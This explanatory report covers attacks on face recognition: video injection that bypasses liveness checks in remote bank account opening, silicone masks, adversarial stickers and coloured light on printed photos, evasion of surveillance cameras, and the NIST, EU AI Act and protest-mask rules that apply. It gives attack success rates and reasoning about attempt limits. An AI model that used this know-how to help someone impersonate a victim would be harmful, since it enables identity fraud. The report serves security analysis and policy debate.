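Remote account opening attracts organised fraudsters who want to impersonate people with good credit records. A bank may allow only three attempts per application, but fraudsters can try many victims. If a gang tried a method that works on 2% of victims on 259 people, the number of accounts in one of the Brazilian police cases, it would open about five accounts. Victims may have to dispute loans taken out in their names, and genuine customers whom the system rejects may be left without a bank account.

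The attacker also owns the camera, typically an ordinary one in a phone or laptop. In digital injection, the attacker replaces the camera's output with a prepared video before the bank's app sends it. The bank's software then examines a video that may contain no paper, silicone or screen edges. NHIMG's *NIST 800-63-4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance* points out that a system can be strong against physical fakes and still accept synthetic video.

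Injecting video also avoids the drop in success that comes with printing and wearing an object. In Shen and colleagues' tests, computed stickers meant to make ArcFace mistake one person for another succeeded 63% of the time in digital pictures and 4% of the time on real faces. Someone who can inject video doesn't need stickers at all, because the video can show the victim's face. Masks are also expensive. Researchers paid $4,000 for each custom silicone mask, so masks of 259 victims would cost more than $1 million at that price.

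Those are good reasons to expect fraudsters to prefer injection, but no official statistics appear to separate injected video from masks and photographs. The Brazilian cases suggest a shift towards digital methods, but their figures show how many accounts police linked to a gang, not how often each method succeeded.

NIST revised its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4, in 2025. A 2024 draft of the volume on opening accounts would have required PAD that lets through fewer than 15% of impersonation attempts. FaceTec, which sells liveness detection, complained that the draft did not require companies to follow the international standard for testing PAD. The revised guidelines also cover injection attacks, and Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that an industry certification scheme has added criteria to match.

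For face login to an existing account, NIST requires presentation attack detection (PAD) and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group. It recommends, but does not require, an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 7%. It also recommends checking the integrity of the camera and the device it is attached to, which makes injection attacks easier to detect.

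### Gates and doors

At a gate, the usual attacker is an impostor with somebody else's passport or badge. Dodging recognition doesn't open the gate, unless the gate only checks for banned people. The impostor gets a few tries before someone comes over to help. The operator chooses the camera and can add depth sensors, infrared and steady lighting, which makes injecting fake images much harder than on a fraudster's own phone. A wrong acceptance may let someone cross a border under a false name, while wrong rejections mostly cause queues.

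A guard's presence matters more here than in the other uses. People readily notice a sheet of glass, a projector or a coloured pattern across somebody's face, but they are much worse at noticing a full-head silicone mask. In the test at the Science Museum, 42 of 54 visitors did not mention one until the researchers told them about mask fraud. If a recogniser accepted 20% of such masks and an officer missed 78%, about 16% would get past both. Guards are therefore most useful against computed objects, which recognisers handle badly.

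An unattended door has no such protection, so an attacker there can use a conspicuous method. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, tested one that shines coloured light on a printed photograph of the target. Under ordinary light, an academic PAD model accepted 7% of the prints as real faces. Under colours chosen to mislead it, and in the best camera position, it accepted 96%. The paper reports an 88% success rate against the whole pipeline.

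Two commercial PAD models passed only 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 such pictures. These rates are lower than the academic model's, probably in part because the commercial products are better. But the researchers had chosen colours to suit the academic model and used random ones on the commercial models, so an attacker who could tune the colours might do better.

Cao and colleagues also surveyed industry workers about how dangerous and accessible different attacks are. They showed participants examples and success rates from published papers and asked which types were most harmful and easiest to carry out. They used the answers to draw up three criteria: how little expertise an attack needs, how quickly someone could learn it, and how cheap and easy it is to run. Participants rated each type from 1 to 5 on these criteria. The coloured-light attack scored highest on all three, followed by other attacks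 based on colour. Computed patches scored well below the coloured-light attack, and faint changes to digital files scored lowest.

This ranking is limited evidence of whether amateurs could carry out these attacks, because no amateur tried any of them. Most participants were engineers, and all said they knew something about adversarial attacks. The researchers also asked them to rate the researchers' own method after describing how simple it was. The attack types came from research on adversarial examples, so nobody rated a plain photograph or a silicone mask.

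Even the number of participants is unclear. The text gives 40, but the table of ages and jobs adds up to 50. The percentages fit 50 better, since 78% is 39 people out of 50 but 31.2 out of 40.

Half of the participants said that customers had already reported attacks of this general kind. The paper describes no specific incident, and some participants worked on self-driving cars or virtual reality, so the reports may not involve attacks such as wearing patterned glasses to fool a bank kiosk. The survey is reasonable evidence that people in the industry worry more about cheap, visible attacks than about subtle ones, but it is weak evidence of what a beginner could achieve.

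### Cameras that search for people

Dodging recognition by a watchlist camera benefits wanted people, but also protesters who have done nothing wrong. "Attacker" is a poor term for these protesters. Impersonation is seldom useful here, except to someone who wants to shift blame onto another person.

A surveillance system can try to recognise the same person in many frames. If an object hides its wearer in 95% of frames and the camera captures 20 usable ones, the system would recognise the wearer at least once 64% of the time, assuming the frames are independent. The real figure is probably lower because successive frames resemble each other. A system that requires several matches before raising an alarm is also easier to evade.

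Surveillance cameras are usually ordinary colour cameras that capture faces at a distance and in changing light. An officer may check each alarm before stopping anyone, which protects people who merely resemble a suspect from being wrongly stopped. The check doesn't catch suspects who dodge recognition, because a missed match raises no alarm.

The EU regulates this use more strictly than the others. The AI Act bans real-time face recognition in public spaces, with exceptions for police in cases such as kidnapping and terrorism, as Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* explains. The Act classes the remote identification it still allows as high-risk. This category excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, according to Statewatch's *Annex I*, which reproduces the legal text. It therefore doesn't cover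 face unlock or most one-to-one checks by banks.

Developers of high-risk systems must make them resilient to outsiders who exploit their weaknesses. The European Commission's *Article 15* calls for measures "where appropriate" against adversarial examples, which it defines as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. That definition covers patterned glasses and a protester's computer-designed makeup, so the law calls for developers of permitted surveillance systems to try to defeat such makeup.

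The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The robustness duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

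### Which requirements can be measured

| Source | Presentation attacks | Adversarial inputs | Limit on successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, login rules | PAD required for faces | Not mentioned | IAPAR below 7%, recommended |
| Android | Tests photographs, screens and printed masks | Mentions lights and patterns but does not test them | 7%, 20% or 30%, by class |
| Apple, Face ID | Describes protection against masks | Not mentioned | None published |
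| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not mentioned by name | Requires measures where appropriate | None |

The numerical limits in the table all concern impersonation, mostly with copies of a face, so a company could meet every one without testing patterned glasses. The only legal duty that mentions adversarial examples sets no numerical limit, and in face recognition it applies mainly to systems that people want to evade.

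Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the article and discuss how such measurements might work. For worn objects, a useful benchmark would have to specify at least the object's size, what its designer knew about the recogniser, and whether the object was meant for impersonation or dodging.

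### Face coverings at protests

In September 2026 Fraser Sampson, a former UK Biometrics Commissioner, called AI-enabled surveillance "a global ID issue for law enforcement" in the full title of *Masking protest*, an article on masks and facial recognition. In England and Wales, police can already order people to remove face coverings in areas where a senior officer has authorised it. A government bill introduced in February 2025 proposed making it an offence to conceal one's identity at a protest in a designated area, with defences for health, religion and work.

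Police and government supporters of such powers argue that masks let a violent minority intimidate others and escape prosecution, because officers often identify suspects from video after the event. Civil-liberties groups such as Liberty reply that peaceful protesters have good reasons to stay anonymous. Some fear an employer or a foreign government, and some would stay at home if attending meant the police could add their face to a database. Both arguments get stronger as facial recognition gets better at identifying people in a crowd.

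A ban on ordinary masks may help face recognition less than either side of the dispute assumes. In the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues, a camera still identified at least 25 of 30 people wearing them. A ban would do more to help officers and other bystanders who know the wearer by sight. Computed makeup hid people far better while leaving the face uncovered, and a power to make somebody take off an item is hard to apply to paint on skin. A ban would therefore affect people who put on a scarf or a surgical mask more than anyone prepared to use a computed design.

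### Practical safeguards

Limits on attempts help less than they seem to. If PAD meets its recommendations, NIST allows ten failed attempts in a row, then up to 90 more with a delay of at least 30 seconds before each. An attacker could use all 100 in about 45 minutes. At an IAPAR of 7%, five independent attempts would have a 30% chance of at least one success, and 100 would almost always include one, though repeated attempts with one mask are not really independent. Keeping the risk from 100 independent attempts below 5% would require an IAPAR of about 0.05%. Apple's limit of five attempts is much safer, but limits per user do not stop a gang from moving on to the next victim.

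A second factor is the best protection against remote fraud on existing accounts. NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical device that the user has, so an impostor with a perfect mask would also have to steal the device. This helps less when the device is a phone that unlocks by face. NIST requires separate face scans for unlocking the phone and logging in, but a mask that passes the first may well pass the second. Account opening is the weakest point because a new customer has no enrolled device yet.

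Supervised capture, in which the customer comes to an office or a staffed kiosk, prevents most injection attacks because the operator controls the camera. Staff can also spot conspicuous objects, though they can overlook a realistic mask. Supervised capture is expensive, but a fraudster who must appear in person for each victim can target far fewer people.

A stricter match threshold works against poor copies but not against good photographs. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, NIST has tightened its required false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The test of custom silicone masks used the same two rates, and no mask passed at the stricter one. On a watchlist camera, however, a stricter threshold makes dodging easier.

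NIST also requires an alternative that does not use biometrics, which people whose faces the system rejects need anyway. This alternative may be stronger than face recognition against an attacker with a good mask, although the usual worry is that attackers will choose it because it is weaker. NIST allows at most ten guesses at a PIN, so an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN and a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit one. People often choose predictable PINs, and a thief can watch the owner enter one, but the owner can change a stolen PIN and cannot change their face.
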